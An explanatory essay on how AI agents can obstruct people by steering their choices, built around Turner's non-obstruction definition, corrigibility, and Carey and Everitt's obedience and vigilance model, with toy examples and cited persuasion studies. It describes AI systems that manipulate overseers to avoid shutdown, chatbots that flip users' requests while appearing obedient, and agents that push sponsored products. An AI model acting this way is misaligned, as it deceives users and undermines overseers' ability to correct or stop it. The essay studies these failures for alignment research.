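# How manipulative AI agents obstruct people by steering their choices

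## How an AI can obstruct a person without blocking anything

Manipulative AI systems change what people do by changing how they choose. They range from chatbots that sell things to hypothetical machines far more capable than any person. Nobody has settled what separates manipulation from legitimate influence such as advice.

Suppose a woman who wants red shoes can use either of two shopping agents. The first refuses to order them. The second will order any pair in the shop, but it talks with every customer for ten minutes, and every customer, including her, ends up buying blue ones. Either way she goes without red shoes. She knows that the first agent took an option away from her, but the second leaves every option open, and she would probably say that she picked the blue shoes herself.

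In a 2020 essay on what he called non-obstruction, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner imagined asking an AI for help buying shoes and ending up with blue ones no matter what he had wanted beforehand. He thought this would probably be manipulation. He described such cases in terms borrowed from game theory.

### Goals, policies and attainable utility

The shopping trip can be drawn as a decision tree, which starts at one point and branches wherever the woman or the agent makes a move. The tips of the branches are the final outcomes: red shoes, blue shoes or no shoes. A goal, or payoff function, gives each final outcome a number for how good it is. The woman's might give 10 to red, 4 to blue and 0 to none.

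Her human policy is how she chooses actions given a goal. Turner writes it as pol(P) for goal P. She would act one way if she wanted red shoes and another way if she wanted blue, and the policy covers both cases and any other goal she might have had. Her attainable utility for a goal is how well she can expect to do on it, acting as she actually would if she had that goal.

Without the AI's influence, the customer buys red shoes and scores 10, which is the baseline. With the refusing agent, the red tip of the tree is gone and the best one left is blue, so her attainable utility is 4. With the talking agent, the red tip is still there, but she chooses blue, so her attainable utility is again 4. (A customer who wanted blue from the start gets what she wants in all three situations.) Informally, an AI is obstructive if activating it lowers a person's attainable utility for at least one goal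 in a stated set. The next section gives the full definition. Both agents obstruct the goal of buying red shoes by the same amount.

That result depends on the words "as she actually would". If attainable utility meant the best score available to a flawless player, the talking agent would leave it at 10 and look harmless, because a flawless player would ignore the talk and order red. Turner's measure reflects how a real person chooses, including her weaknesses, so an agent can lower it by influencing only the person. His definition covers what would actually happen after activation, whatever the agent's motives, so an AI can be obstructive by accident. Turner also concedes that real people do not have a payoff function; he wanted to understand the simple case first.

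The talking agent doesn't need to lie, either. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a small simulation in which one program asks a shopper a question and another picks a product based on the answer. In one example, two pairs of headphones are available throughout. Pair A is far better on one feature, pair B is far better on comfort, and they tie on battery life. The first program asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated shoppers both truthfully answer "comfort", and both get pair B. This suits the shopper who cares most about comfort, for whom B scores 0.801 on Li's scale and A scores 0.530. But the other shopper cares most about the feature the question left out, and for him A scores 0.760 and B only 0.525.

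Li ran 40 such cases. When the questioning program was told to leave out the rival product's strength, the share of cases ending in the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%. When it was told only that the platform profits from one product, no choice changed. The shoppers and their preferences were invented, and a program made the final choice, so the study is not evidence of how real shops behave. It does show that a truthful exchange can stop a person's preferences from determining what they get.

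### Force, deception, persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually locate manipulation by its neighbours. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, names three of them: rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

Force removes or overrides a person's options, as when the agent cancels her order for red shoes. Coercion is force by threat, as when the agent threatens to close her account unless she takes the blue pair. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. She sensibly picks the only acceptable option the threat leaves her.

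Deception aims to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. For example, an AI agent might tell a shopper that the red shoes have sold out when there are forty boxes in the warehouse. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that she can weigh and reject. For example, the agent might tell the shopper that many buyers returned the red shoes with split soles, and show her their reviews.

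Manipulation is, roughly, influence on choice that is neither rational persuasion nor force. The agent asks whether red might be a bit much for her new office, brings it up again, and sounds disappointed each time she returns to the red pair. Deception also fits this definition, and Carroll and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. But an agent can also manipulate someone using only true statements. In their example, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells him about real recent crashes.

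People often obstruct each other without blocking anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has run out of good reasons but still wants Tonya to do as he prefers. He can charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, play up a fear, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. Most of these tactics leave her free to do what she had planned. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that manipulation, unlike coercion, corrupts the way a person reaches decisions without interfering with her options.

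The line between manipulation and force is not sharp, though. If Irving threatens to end the friendship, he removes one of Tonya's options (doing as she likes and keeping him as a friend), yet most people would sooner call this manipulation than force. Defining manipulation as influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion also includes too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that one good suit does little to justify, and graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put a smoker off smoking without telling him anything new. Neither is rational persuasion in a strict sense, but few people object to either. People can therefore accept the definition and still dispute which of the influences it covers are wrong, and why.

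### Turner's remark and its two tests

In a list of examples, Turner classes calculators as not obstructive and a machine that turns everything into paperclips as very obstructive. He also classes manipulative agents as obstructive, explaining in a parenthesis that they "trick the human policies into steering towards non-reflectively-endorsed leaf nodes". Leaf nodes are the endpoints of the decision tree, and reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unhurried thought.

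Turner's line contains two tests. He calls manipulative agents obstructive, which implies that people lose some ability to reach their goals. He also says these agents steer people toward outcomes that those people would not endorse on reflection, which adds a judgment about the outcome. The shoe shop case meets both tests, since the woman does worse by her own goal and would presumably regret it, but other cases may meet only one.

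A man who is trying to give up gambling asks an agent late one night to find a casino that will take his card, and it finds one. The agent has not reduced any of his abilities. It has raised his attainable utility for the goal he had that night, and if he had wanted to stay away from casinos then, he would not have asked. He would still reject the outcome on reflection.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people who read a lot of eBooks each chose a title from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored and did not disclose this to participants in the main comparison. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 26.8% when a chatbot listed sponsored books first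 but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books.

The sponsored books were picked at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to readers' tastes. The jump to 61.2% therefore means that the sponsor's interest determined much of what the readers' own preferences would otherwise have determined. The readers seem to have become less able to get the book they would have picked unaided, though perhaps no less able to get a decent book. Yet when Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, readers who had faced the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and most of those who had kept it the first time kept it again.

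Turning down a dollar is a limited form of reflection, and most people in every group had taken the dollar to begin with. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the two tests agree.

### The older demand that a correctable AI must not manipulate

The worry about manipulation predates Turner's essay. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they listed four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

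The ban on manipulation exists because correction can interfere with almost any goal an agent pursues. Suppose the programmers can press a shutdown button. A capable agent could disable or guard the button, but it could also leave the button working and talk the programmers out of pressing it.

In an invented example, an agent scores 10 if it keeps working and 0 if it shuts down, and there is a one in two chance that the programmers press the shutdown button, so it expects 5. If it spends 1 point of effort on soothing the programmers, the chance of a press falls to one in ten. It then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so it does better by soothing them. Raising the score for shutdown to 10 removes this incentive, since the agent then expects 10 if it leaves the programmers alone and 9.1 if it soothes them. But if the score for shutdown is 20, the agent does better by provoking them into pressing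 the button. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent prefers to prevent the press when the score for shutdown is below some value (7.75 with these numbers), and prefers to cause a press when the score is above some value.

An obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for manipulation. Some researchers reject this because the agent would then have reason to look for ways to influence its programmers' beliefs that the penalty's definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that never looks for them.

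The paper does not define manipulation. In its proof, an action counts as manipulative if taking it requires the agent to give something up and makes a button press less likely. The paper states that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its subsystems safe may also reassure its programmers, and so make a press less likely, without manipulating anyone.

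Recent work still makes this demand. Nayebi (2026) starts from the 2015 conditions for a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) describes how to construct goals under which a system accepts shutdown and changes to its goals, and tests the method on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer, and analyses non-obstruction alongside it. It is difficult to determine which kinds of influence are inappropriate.

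### Three views

The first view keeps the part of Turner's remark about ability, and holds that influence is manipulative when it leaves people less able to get what they want, across the range of things they might have wanted. An observer can in principle check this without knowing what anyone is thinking, by asking whether different wishes still lead to different results. Turner leaned toward this view. He suspected that "unwanted manipulation" was the wrong thing to define directly and expected a good theory to account for it indirectly.

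The second view keeps the endorsement condition, so steering is legitimate if the person would approve of it after informed, unhurried thought. This works well for the gambler's case. It also allows for influences that change what a person wants in ways she welcomes, as happens to many people who take up music or have children.

On the third view, manipulation is wrong because of how it influences a person, whatever the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He helps her carry out her own decision, and she may well thank him later, but many people would still say he should have found another way if there was one.

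An AI that shapes its user's instructions can obey every one of them and still be the one deciding, so obedience may be weak evidence that the user is in control. Endorsement has a similar weakness, because a system that can change what people choose may also be able to change what they approve of afterwards. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent, whereas Carroll and colleagues start from incentives, where a behaviour is incentivised if it raises the reward the system gets in training, whether or not anyone intends it. A recommender system rewarded for viewing time could learn to exploit people's reluctance to abandon a long series, even if no engineer wanted it to. The views above also require different evidence. Testing for lost ability requires knowing what people would have chosen without the AI, testing for endorsement requires asking them once they know what it did,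 and finding a fault in the process requires looking at the conversation itself.

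## First view: manipulation is a loss of ability to reach one's goals

Turner's definition compares how well a person can do with an AI switched on and with it switched off. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off)

V(P, on) is her attainable utility for P if the AI is switched on, and V(P, off) is her attainable utility for P if it is never switched on. She follows pol(P) in both cases. The AI is obstructive with respect to S if V(P, on) is lower than V(P, off) for at least one goal P in S.

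Turner measures attainable utility over a reasonable period, such as a year, and allows it to drop a tiny amount, since switching on any machine takes some resources. He also excludes silly goals from S, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs.

### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrates the definition with a small game. A person first decides whether to switch on an AI. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs, but not pancakes. If she switches it on, the AI chooses from all three, and the game ends.

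Suppose the AI always chooses pancakes, and a dog lover gives 10 points to dogs, 3 to donuts and 1 to pancakes. She gets dogs with the AI off and pancakes with it on, so her score falls from 10 to 1. A pancake lover who gives 10 to pancakes, 3 to donuts and 0 to dogs gets donuts with the AI off and pancakes with it on, so his score rises from 3 to 10. The AI therefore obstructs the dog lover's goal and helps with the pancake lover's. An AI that always chose donuts would obstruct everyone who prefers dogs to donuts, and one that always chose dogs would obstruct everyone who prefers donuts to dogs.

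Turner admits that this game is unfair to the AI, which has a single policy and doesn't know what the person wants, so it can't avoid getting in somebody's way. But the person does know what she wants, and pol(P) changes with P, so an AI can serve many goals at once by leaving her a move. If we change the game so that the AI makes pancakes and then lets her choose among all three outcomes, the dog lover still scores 10 and the pancake lover now scores 10 too. Turner's own example is an AI that gives someone a lot of money and then shuts itself off. This could help her achieve a goal or its exact opposite.

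Goals that she doesn't have matter because an AI can serve her actual goal by luck. Suppose she loves pancakes. An AI that always chooses pancakes serves that goal very well, but it would have chosen them even if she hated them. Turner thinks designers are in a similar position, because they don't know people's real goals well enough to write them down. If they build an AI that doesn't obstruct people in pursuing any of a broad set of goals, they can guess wrong about what people want and still try again.

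Since pol(P) reflects a person's real abilities, the verdict also depends on how capable she is. Turner says that if people were far more intelligent, switching on the paperclip machine might not be a big deal, because they could stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a version of non-obstruction is equivalent to obeying the human and keeping her vigilant. Turner's comparison holds the goal P fixed on both sides, so an AI that changes P needs separate treatment.

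### The shoe shop in numbers

In this invented example, a shop sells red, blue and green shoes, and a customer is equally likely to want each colour. The colour she wants is worth 1 to her and the others 0, so her attainable utility for a goal is her chance of going home with the colour she wants.

Shopping alone, she gets the right pair with probability 0.7. Her mistakes split evenly, so she buys each wrong colour with probability 0.15. An honest adviser raises her chance of getting the right pair to 0.9 and cuts the chance of each wrong colour to 0.05. A manipulator persuades everyone to buy the blue pair.

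| Situation | Attainable utility if she wants red | If she wants blue | If she wants green | Mutual information between goal and purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 bits |
| Honest adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.02 bits |
| Manipulator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The honest adviser is non-obstructive because 0.9 is at least 0.7 for every goal. The manipulator obstructs the goals of buying red and buying green, which each lose 0.7, but helps with the goal of buying blue, which gains 0.3. Customers who wanted blue all along would have no reason to complain, so surveying only them would not reveal a problem.

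The last column shows how much the purchase depends on the goal. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Before an observer knows what the customer wants, each colour is equally likely, and his uncertainty about the purchase is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once he knows her goal, the uncertainty that remains if she shops alone is

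−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 2 × 0.15 log₂ 0.15) = 1.181 bits

The difference is 0.404 bits. With the honest adviser, only 0.569 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 1.016 bits. With the manipulator, the observer already knows that she will buy blue, so learning her goal gives him no more information about her choice.

It matters that Turner checks each goal separately, because an AI can raise a person's average ability to achieve goals and still obstruct them. If 80% of customers happened to want blue, the manipulator would raise the share who go home with the right pair from 70% to 80%, but anyone who wanted red or green would have no chance. Turner calls a person's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution their "power". An AI that is non-obstructive with respect to S can't lower this average, however one weights the goals in S.

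These numbers don't depend on how the adviser gets its results. If it got 90% of customers into the right shoes by lying, it would score as well as the honest one. Turner claims only that non-obstruction prevents harmful manipulation, where harm means a worse result for some goal in S. Anyone who thinks the lies are manipulative even when the shoes are right needs a different definition.

### The same choice whatever you wanted

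One sign of manipulation is that people act the same way whatever they would have preferred, as they do with the manipulator in the shoe shop. Turner's remark about ending up with blue shoes points to this sign, which is easier to look for than a loss of ability.

In the shoe shop the sign is reliable. Suppose that purchases don't depend on wishes, either because everyone buys blue or because a salesman hands out colours at random. Then every customer has the same chances of buying red, blue and green, and those chances add up to 1. When customers shop alone, they have a 0.7 chance of getting the colour they want, whichever it is, and these chances add up to 2.1 over the three colours. So the chance must have fallen for at least one colour, and a customer who wanted that colour is worse off.

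*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a more general result about "goal revelation", its term for the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. When the goals are equally likely and no outcome satisfies two of them, goal revelation has a minimum that rises with the person's average ability to reach the goals. For the honest adviser's success rate of 90%, the minimum is 1.02 bits, which is exactly how much information the purchases carry about the person's goal.

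The argument fails when one action serves many goals. Three people work in an office. One wants to finish a report, one wants to catch a train, and one wants to buy his daughter a birthday present. A fire starts in the basement, the alarm rings, and all three walk down the same stairs. As in the shoe shop, what they do no longer depends on what they want. But if each would have had an even chance of getting out in time without the alarm, and is nearly certain to get out with it, then the alarm has raised attainable utility for all three goals, because each person has to survive to reach theirs.

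Now suppose there was no fire, and somebody set off the alarm as a prank. The same people walk down the same stairs, and their behaviour is just as independent of their goals, but this time they have gained nothing, the report is late and the train has gone. We can't tell the two alarms apart by checking whether people's behaviour depends on their goals, but the alarms differ in attainable utility.

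The sign depends on how long the observer watches. An hour after the real fire, the survivors are doing different things again, and their goals once more show in their behaviour. Some goals also never diverge. If all three people mainly want to be alive tonight, one outcome satisfies everyone, and observing it won't show who wanted what.

Honest advice can lead everyone to the same choice and still help them. Suppose the red and green shoes fall apart within a week, and the adviser tells customers so. They all buy blue. A customer who hoped for red might give 10 to a red pair that lasts, 4 to a blue pair that lasts and 1 to any pair that falls apart. Without the warning she would have bought red and scored 1, and with it she scores 4. But if the set of goals S covered only colour, not durability, the same warning would count as obstructive. So whoever applies the definition has to describe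 people's goals in enough detail to avoid misclassifying good advice.

Mutual information between people's wishes and their purchases can also be high when nobody can reach their goal. For example, an adviser might get blue shoes for everyone who wants red, green for everyone who wants blue, and red for everyone who wants green. Wishes then completely determine purchases, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits, more than the honest adviser achieves. But nobody gets the right shoes, so attainable utility is 0 for all three goals.

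Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case with two goals. With a working interface, a person reaches whichever goal she pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise ends up at the same failure outcome for either goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections so that pursuing each goal has the effect that pursuing the other used to have, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but she never reaches the goal she pursues. They prove that no function of goal revelation alone can guarantee any ability to reach goals.

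A customer who understood the contrary adviser and wanted red would ask for green and get red. Her attainable utility would then be 1, so the adviser wouldn't be obstructing her. Turner's definition gives the correct result here because it depends on what she would actually do, including whether she would work out how the adviser behaves.

Comparing how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance shows why the sign fails. Chance here means the share of all the goals that a typical outcome happens to satisfy. In the shoe shop, chance is one in three. The honest adviser's customers succeed 90% of the time, the contrary adviser's customers never succeed, and the manipulator's customers succeed exactly one time in three. When everyone leaves the burning building and being alive is all that anyone wanted, they succeed 100% of the time, but chance is also 100%.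 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if the two rates differ, goal revelation is above zero. Zero goal revelation therefore means that the rates are equal, which can happen because people have lost control over the result or because everyone is getting what they want.

In ordinary conditions, when people's choices reveal less about their goals, they also tend to be less able to reach those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and gave the person eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was someone's goal. The situation in which people could best reach their goals ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, but it ranked first in only 42% of environments. The simulation also left out swapped goals and outcomes that nobody cares about, both of which would have made the match worse. So it makes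 sense to investigate an agent whose users all make the same choice, but whether it obstructs them depends on whether they have lost attainable utility.

### How far people can change the AI

In 2021 Turner published a measure that applies the idea of dependence to the correction of an AI. He called it policy-modification corrigibility. The question is how much a person's choice of policy at one time can determine the AI's policy at a later time:

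max over p of I(human policy at time t; AI policy at time n | state at t, AI policy at t)

Here I is mutual information, n is later than t, and p is a probability distribution over the policies that the person can think of and follow. The vertical bar means that the state of the world and the AI's policy at time t are already known. The maximum is the largest mutual information that any choice of p gives. If the person can reliably give the AI any of eight policies, the measure is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the AI ends up with the same policy whatever the person does, the measure is 0.

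The AI's policy is different from its actions. An AI that always jumps left when the person does would not score well, because she can't change that policy.

Turner illustrated the measure with a person and an AI who are deciding whether a room's walls should be red or blue. The person can attempt a colour, insist on a colour, or enter a new policy for the AI at a terminal. The AI can leave things alone, switch the terminal on or off, or influence the colour in one of three ways:

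- If it persuades, it overrides a person who is merely attempting a colour, but not one who insists.
- If it manipulates, it chooses a strength of x%. With that probability the walls turn the AI's colour whatever the person does, and any change she was trying to make to its policy fails.
- If it forces, the walls turn its colour for certain, and it ignores every correction.

Persuasion doesn't change the measure, because the person could still follow a policy that ignores it. Manipulation lowers the measure, and stronger manipulation lowers it more. Force reduces it to the minimum. In a simple case, suppose the person can give the AI only one of two new policies. If the AI only persuades her, she has 1 bit of influence over its policy. If it manipulates her at 60% strength, her choice gets through 40% of the time, so she has 0.4 bits. If it forces her, she has 0 bits.

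The result depends entirely on the 60% figure, which Turner assumed. He wrote that in real life an AI would override people by giving them biased information or playing on their emotions. A commenter objected that somebody would first have to decide which messages count as overriding a person, and that an AI would be free to use any they forgot to include. That seems right. The example shows how manipulation of a known strength affects a person's control, but not how to work out that strength from a conversation.

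Turner's 2021 measure and non-obstruction also treat the talking shoe agent differently. Suppose every customer could ignore the talk if she decided to, but none of them does. Non-obstruction still counts the talk against the agent, because it depends on what people would do. Turner's measure depends on what people could do and takes the most favourable distribution of policies, so similar talk aimed at someone correcting an AI might not lower it at all. Non-obstruction is better for studying manipulation, because manipulation often works on people who could have resisted.

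A person can also have influence over many things without being able to get what they want. Turner based his measure, policy-modification corrigibility, on empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions could influence the future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can either let a person reach any of four goals or block all four and unlock a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. Over three steps, the useless switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 bits when she can reach every goal. An AI could likewise score well on policy-modification corrigibility by letting people change thousands of details that make no difference.

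Turner knew that the measure could be high even for an AI that did the opposite of whatever people entered at the terminal, or for one that killed them just before making the change they had asked for. He said the measure was a way to quantify one part of corrigibility, and that having a smart AI optimize it would be unsafe.

### Collman's objection: compared with what?

Suppose a hostile AI is about to kill everyone. If someone switches on a second AI and it kills everyone first, the second AI has not obstructed anyone by Turner's definition, because people would have done just as badly with it off. Turner mentioned this case himself. In a reply to Turner's essay, Joe Collman argued that comparing outcomes with the AI on and off causes problems well beyond this case.

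Collman expected people to become very good at reshaping the world even without the AI, and to aim at the wrong thing. In his deliberately silly example, they mistakenly build a machine that creates a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. This outcome is very good for one goal in S and poor for most of the others. A new AI that must be non-obstructive can't leave the hairstyle lovers worse off than they would have been without it, so it can't help people give up a little of that utopia for something that would suit them far better on the whole. Collman thought the AI might even have to lock in the hairstyles early and irreversibly, because it would foresee that people would change their minds.

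Turner replied that V(P, off) measures how well people would do at each goal if they were trying to achieve it, not the value of whatever would happen by default. He expected that people who wanted something other than 1980s hair would mostly find reasonable ways of getting it.

Collman answered that people can try their best for many different goals and make the same catastrophic mistake each time. pol(P) is then poor for all of those goals, which makes it a poor standard for judging an AI. He also didn't think that assuming people pursue their goals well would fix this. An AI could then pass the test while putting people on a narrow path between two cliffs, where an expert would be fine but real people would fall off. This second problem arises only if the formula assumes an idealised person. Turner's formula is meant to reflect people's real abilities, so it avoids the cliff problem, but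 it still has the hairstyle problem.

Collman's other example is more ordinary, and I think more troubling.

Suppose that people can't yet tell two goals, P and Q, apart, so they act the same way whichever one they want. Their present plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good for P. An AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. People who don't yet know which goal is theirs would surely want to hear about this plan. But they would then adopt it, and attainable utility for Q would fall from 100 to 99, so the strict rule forbids the AI from telling them.

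After the two men talked, Collman reported that they agreed this was a problem, and that Turner had suggested allowing a small margin. For instance, attainable utility with the AI on might have to be at least 98% of what it is with the AI off, for every goal in S. The AI could then mention the better plan, since 99 is more than 98. Collman accepted that a margin would deal with the likely cases. It would also let humanity spend a few thousand years thinking before committing to anything, which he guessed would lower attainable utility by less than 2%. He wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given S, but didn't see one.

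Allowing a margin lets losses accumulate if the baseline moves with each new AI. Suppose 35 AIs arrive one after another, and each leaves people with 98% of the attainable utility they had just before it. Each AI passes, but together they leave people with only about 49% of what they started with (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Turner had described a similar case, in which people switch on a series of systems that maximize ad clicks, and each system makes it slightly harder for them to do anything else. He proposed comparing an AI with a sensible fixed state of affairs, such as the early 21st century, instead of with the world just before it was switched on.

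Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a fixed baseline for an AI that can only give advice. He defines a person's loss as what she could have attained alone at the start, judged by her original goal, minus what she can attain after the advice has had its effect. If the adviser helps her, the loss can be negative. Oberman acknowledges that this baseline is flawed because people's unaided skills fade when they stop using them. In his example, a driver finds that an assistant's directions are usually right and stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

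An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. At first the driver arrives on time 90% of the time without help. A year later she would manage only 60% without the assistant, and with it she manages 75%, because it takes her past the shops of companies that pay for this. The assistant helps her by 15 percentage points compared with switching it off today, but it has set her back by 15 compared with her original ability. If we use today's baseline, we credit the assistant with making up for a weakness that it helped to cause, but if we use the original one, we compare her with an ability that she wouldn't get back by switching it off.

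Collman suggested another baseline, in which people don't have the AI but know everything it knows. This would remove the AI's reason to hide information from them. He soon came to doubt the idea, because real people don't know those things, and an AI that only had to match what well-informed people would do could leave badly informed people with terrible results.

Turner's broader reply was that non-obstruction is a frame for analysis, not a design rule. Nobody can work out pol(P) for a real person and every goal she might have. He wanted to explain why people would want an AI they can correct, and he never proposed that an AI should search for policies that satisfy the inequality. He compared non-obstruction to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a method of getting to the moon.

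This answers the worry that an AI would exploit the rule, since no AI is following it. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the better plan for P and Q. Someone who uses the strict definition only to classify AIs must still call the informative AI obstructive and the silent one harmless, and Collman said he didn't see how calling the definition a frame changed that. The margin fixes this case because Q loses so little. If the news lowered Q's attainable utility by 10% and doubled P's, the AI would fail the test again, though many people unsure of their goal would still want to be told.

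## Why obeying instructions is not enough when the AI shaped them

Anyone can check whether an AI follows its user's instructions, so obedience looks like a more practical safeguard than Turner's comparison, which is impractical to calculate. But obedience protects the user only if her instructions reflect what she wants, and the AI may have influenced them.

Carey and Everitt study this problem with a small model. Their example is a highly competent chatbot, trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that she doesn't ask it to stop. It might also ignore her when she does ask, for instance by opening a new chat window. The model has six variables:

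- Latent values, l. This is 1 if the user wants to continue and 0 if she wants to stop, with even odds.
- Manipulate, m. This is the chatbot's first choice, 1 for manipulating her and 0 for leaving her alone.
- Request, h. She asks it to continue (1) or to shut down (0). If the chatbot leaves her alone, h equals l. If it manipulates her, her request flips, so she asks for the opposite of what she wants.
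- Obey, o. This is the chatbot's second choice. It obeys by setting o equal to h, and it inverts her request by setting o to 1 − h.
- Shut down, s. This always equals o, and 0 means that the chatbot has shut down.
- Utility, u = s(2l − 1). She gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down, 1 if it continues and she wanted that, and −1 if it continues and she didn't.

The expected utility of a policy is the average of its results for the two kinds of user.

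| Chatbot's policy | Utility if she wants to continue | Utility if she wants to stop | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect and obey | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The chatbot that manipulates and obeys always does exactly what the user asks, so a log of her requests would show perfect compliance. Yet it is the only one of the four chatbots that leaves her worse off than if it had shut down immediately. As with the contrary shoe adviser, what she wants fully determines the result, but she gets the opposite.

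If a chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, it can work out her original goal, since it flipped the request itself, and carry that out instead. She gets as good a result as she would from a chatbot that left her alone, but she doesn't control the result, because the chatbot does the opposite of whatever she says.

A chatbot trained to maximise conversation time would be unlikely to talk people into leaving, though the flipped requests imply that it does. In a more realistic variation, it persuades every user to ask to continue and then obeys. Users who wanted to continue gain 1 and users who wanted to stop lose 1, so the expected utility is 0, the same as for shutting down. This average hides the harm to users who wanted to stop. Under Turner's definition, the two wishes would count as separate goals, and the chatbot would be obstructing the wish to stop.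 Inverting the requests no longer helps, because everyone makes the same request and the chatbot can't tell from it who wants to stop.

### If the user wanted something else

To test whether a person is really in control, Carey and Everitt ask what would happen if she changed her mind. They imagine that the user of the manipulate-and-invert chatbot "just wants to be obeyed" but makes requests in the same way as before. Her expected utility with this chatbot falls to −1, whereas it would be 0 if someone forced the chatbot to shut down. The chatbot obstructs her because it does worse than shutdown for this goal.

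Read literally, the formula for the new goal, gᵁ(m) = h, sets her utility equal to her request, which would give 1/2 with or without the forced shutdown. The values of −1 and 0 follow if she instead gets 1 when the chatbot does what she asked and −1 when it doesn't. The inverting chatbot never does what she asked, so she always gets −1. A forced shutdown matches her request half the time, so she averages 0. With the chatbot that respects and obeys, she would get 1.

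Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, whether or not she asks it to. The inverting chatbot meets this condition. Such agents are attractive because nobody has to supervise them constantly, but they depend on a correct picture of what the person wants. Under some further assumptions, Carey and Everitt prove that an agent unsure of her values can be shutdown aligned only by letting her give an accurate instruction and then following it.

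### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt then define three conditions an agent could meet. In the formulas, H = 0 means a request to shut down, S = 0 means the agent shuts down, and U with the subscript S=0 is the utility the person would get if the agent shut down after its first choice.

An agent is **obedient** if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The term do(H = 0) means we set the request to "shut down", whatever she would otherwise have said. The condition therefore covers requests she never makes. It doesn't cover requests to continue, so an agent that always shuts down is obedient.

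A person is **vigilant** if she asks for shutdown whenever she needs it:

if E[U | her information] < E[U_{S=0} | her information], then H = 0

An agent ensures vigilance if this condition holds with probability 1. The expectations in it reflect what the agent will actually do, but they use only the information the person has. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who knows nothing about the agent can stay vigilant by always asking, and better information lets her ask less often.

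An agent is **cautious** if shutting it down does no harm on average, that is, if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

Together, obedience, caution and vigilance guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. The chatbot that respects and obeys meets all three conditions. The one that manipulates and obeys is obedient and cautious, but it doesn't ensure vigilance, because it manipulates users who want to stop into asking it to continue.

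The agent that manipulates its user and inverts her instructions isn't obedient. The user still counts as vigilant, because the agent stops by itself whenever she wants it to and she never needs to ask. A person can therefore be vigilant and still be manipulated. She stops being vigilant only if she fails to stop an agent that she would be better off stopping.

### The theorem

After Turner's essay, Michael Dennis suggested that an AI might be non-obstructive only if it is corrigible. Carey and Everitt partly confirm this in their Theorem 14, which shows that an agent both obeys the person and keeps them vigilant if and only if it stays non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance.

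A change here consists of a new goal for the person and a new way of making requests, which correspond to Turner's P and pol(P). It preserves vigilance if she remains vigilant in every circumstance where she was vigilant before. The agent is non-obstructive if, after each such change, her expected utility is at least what she would get from shutdown:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

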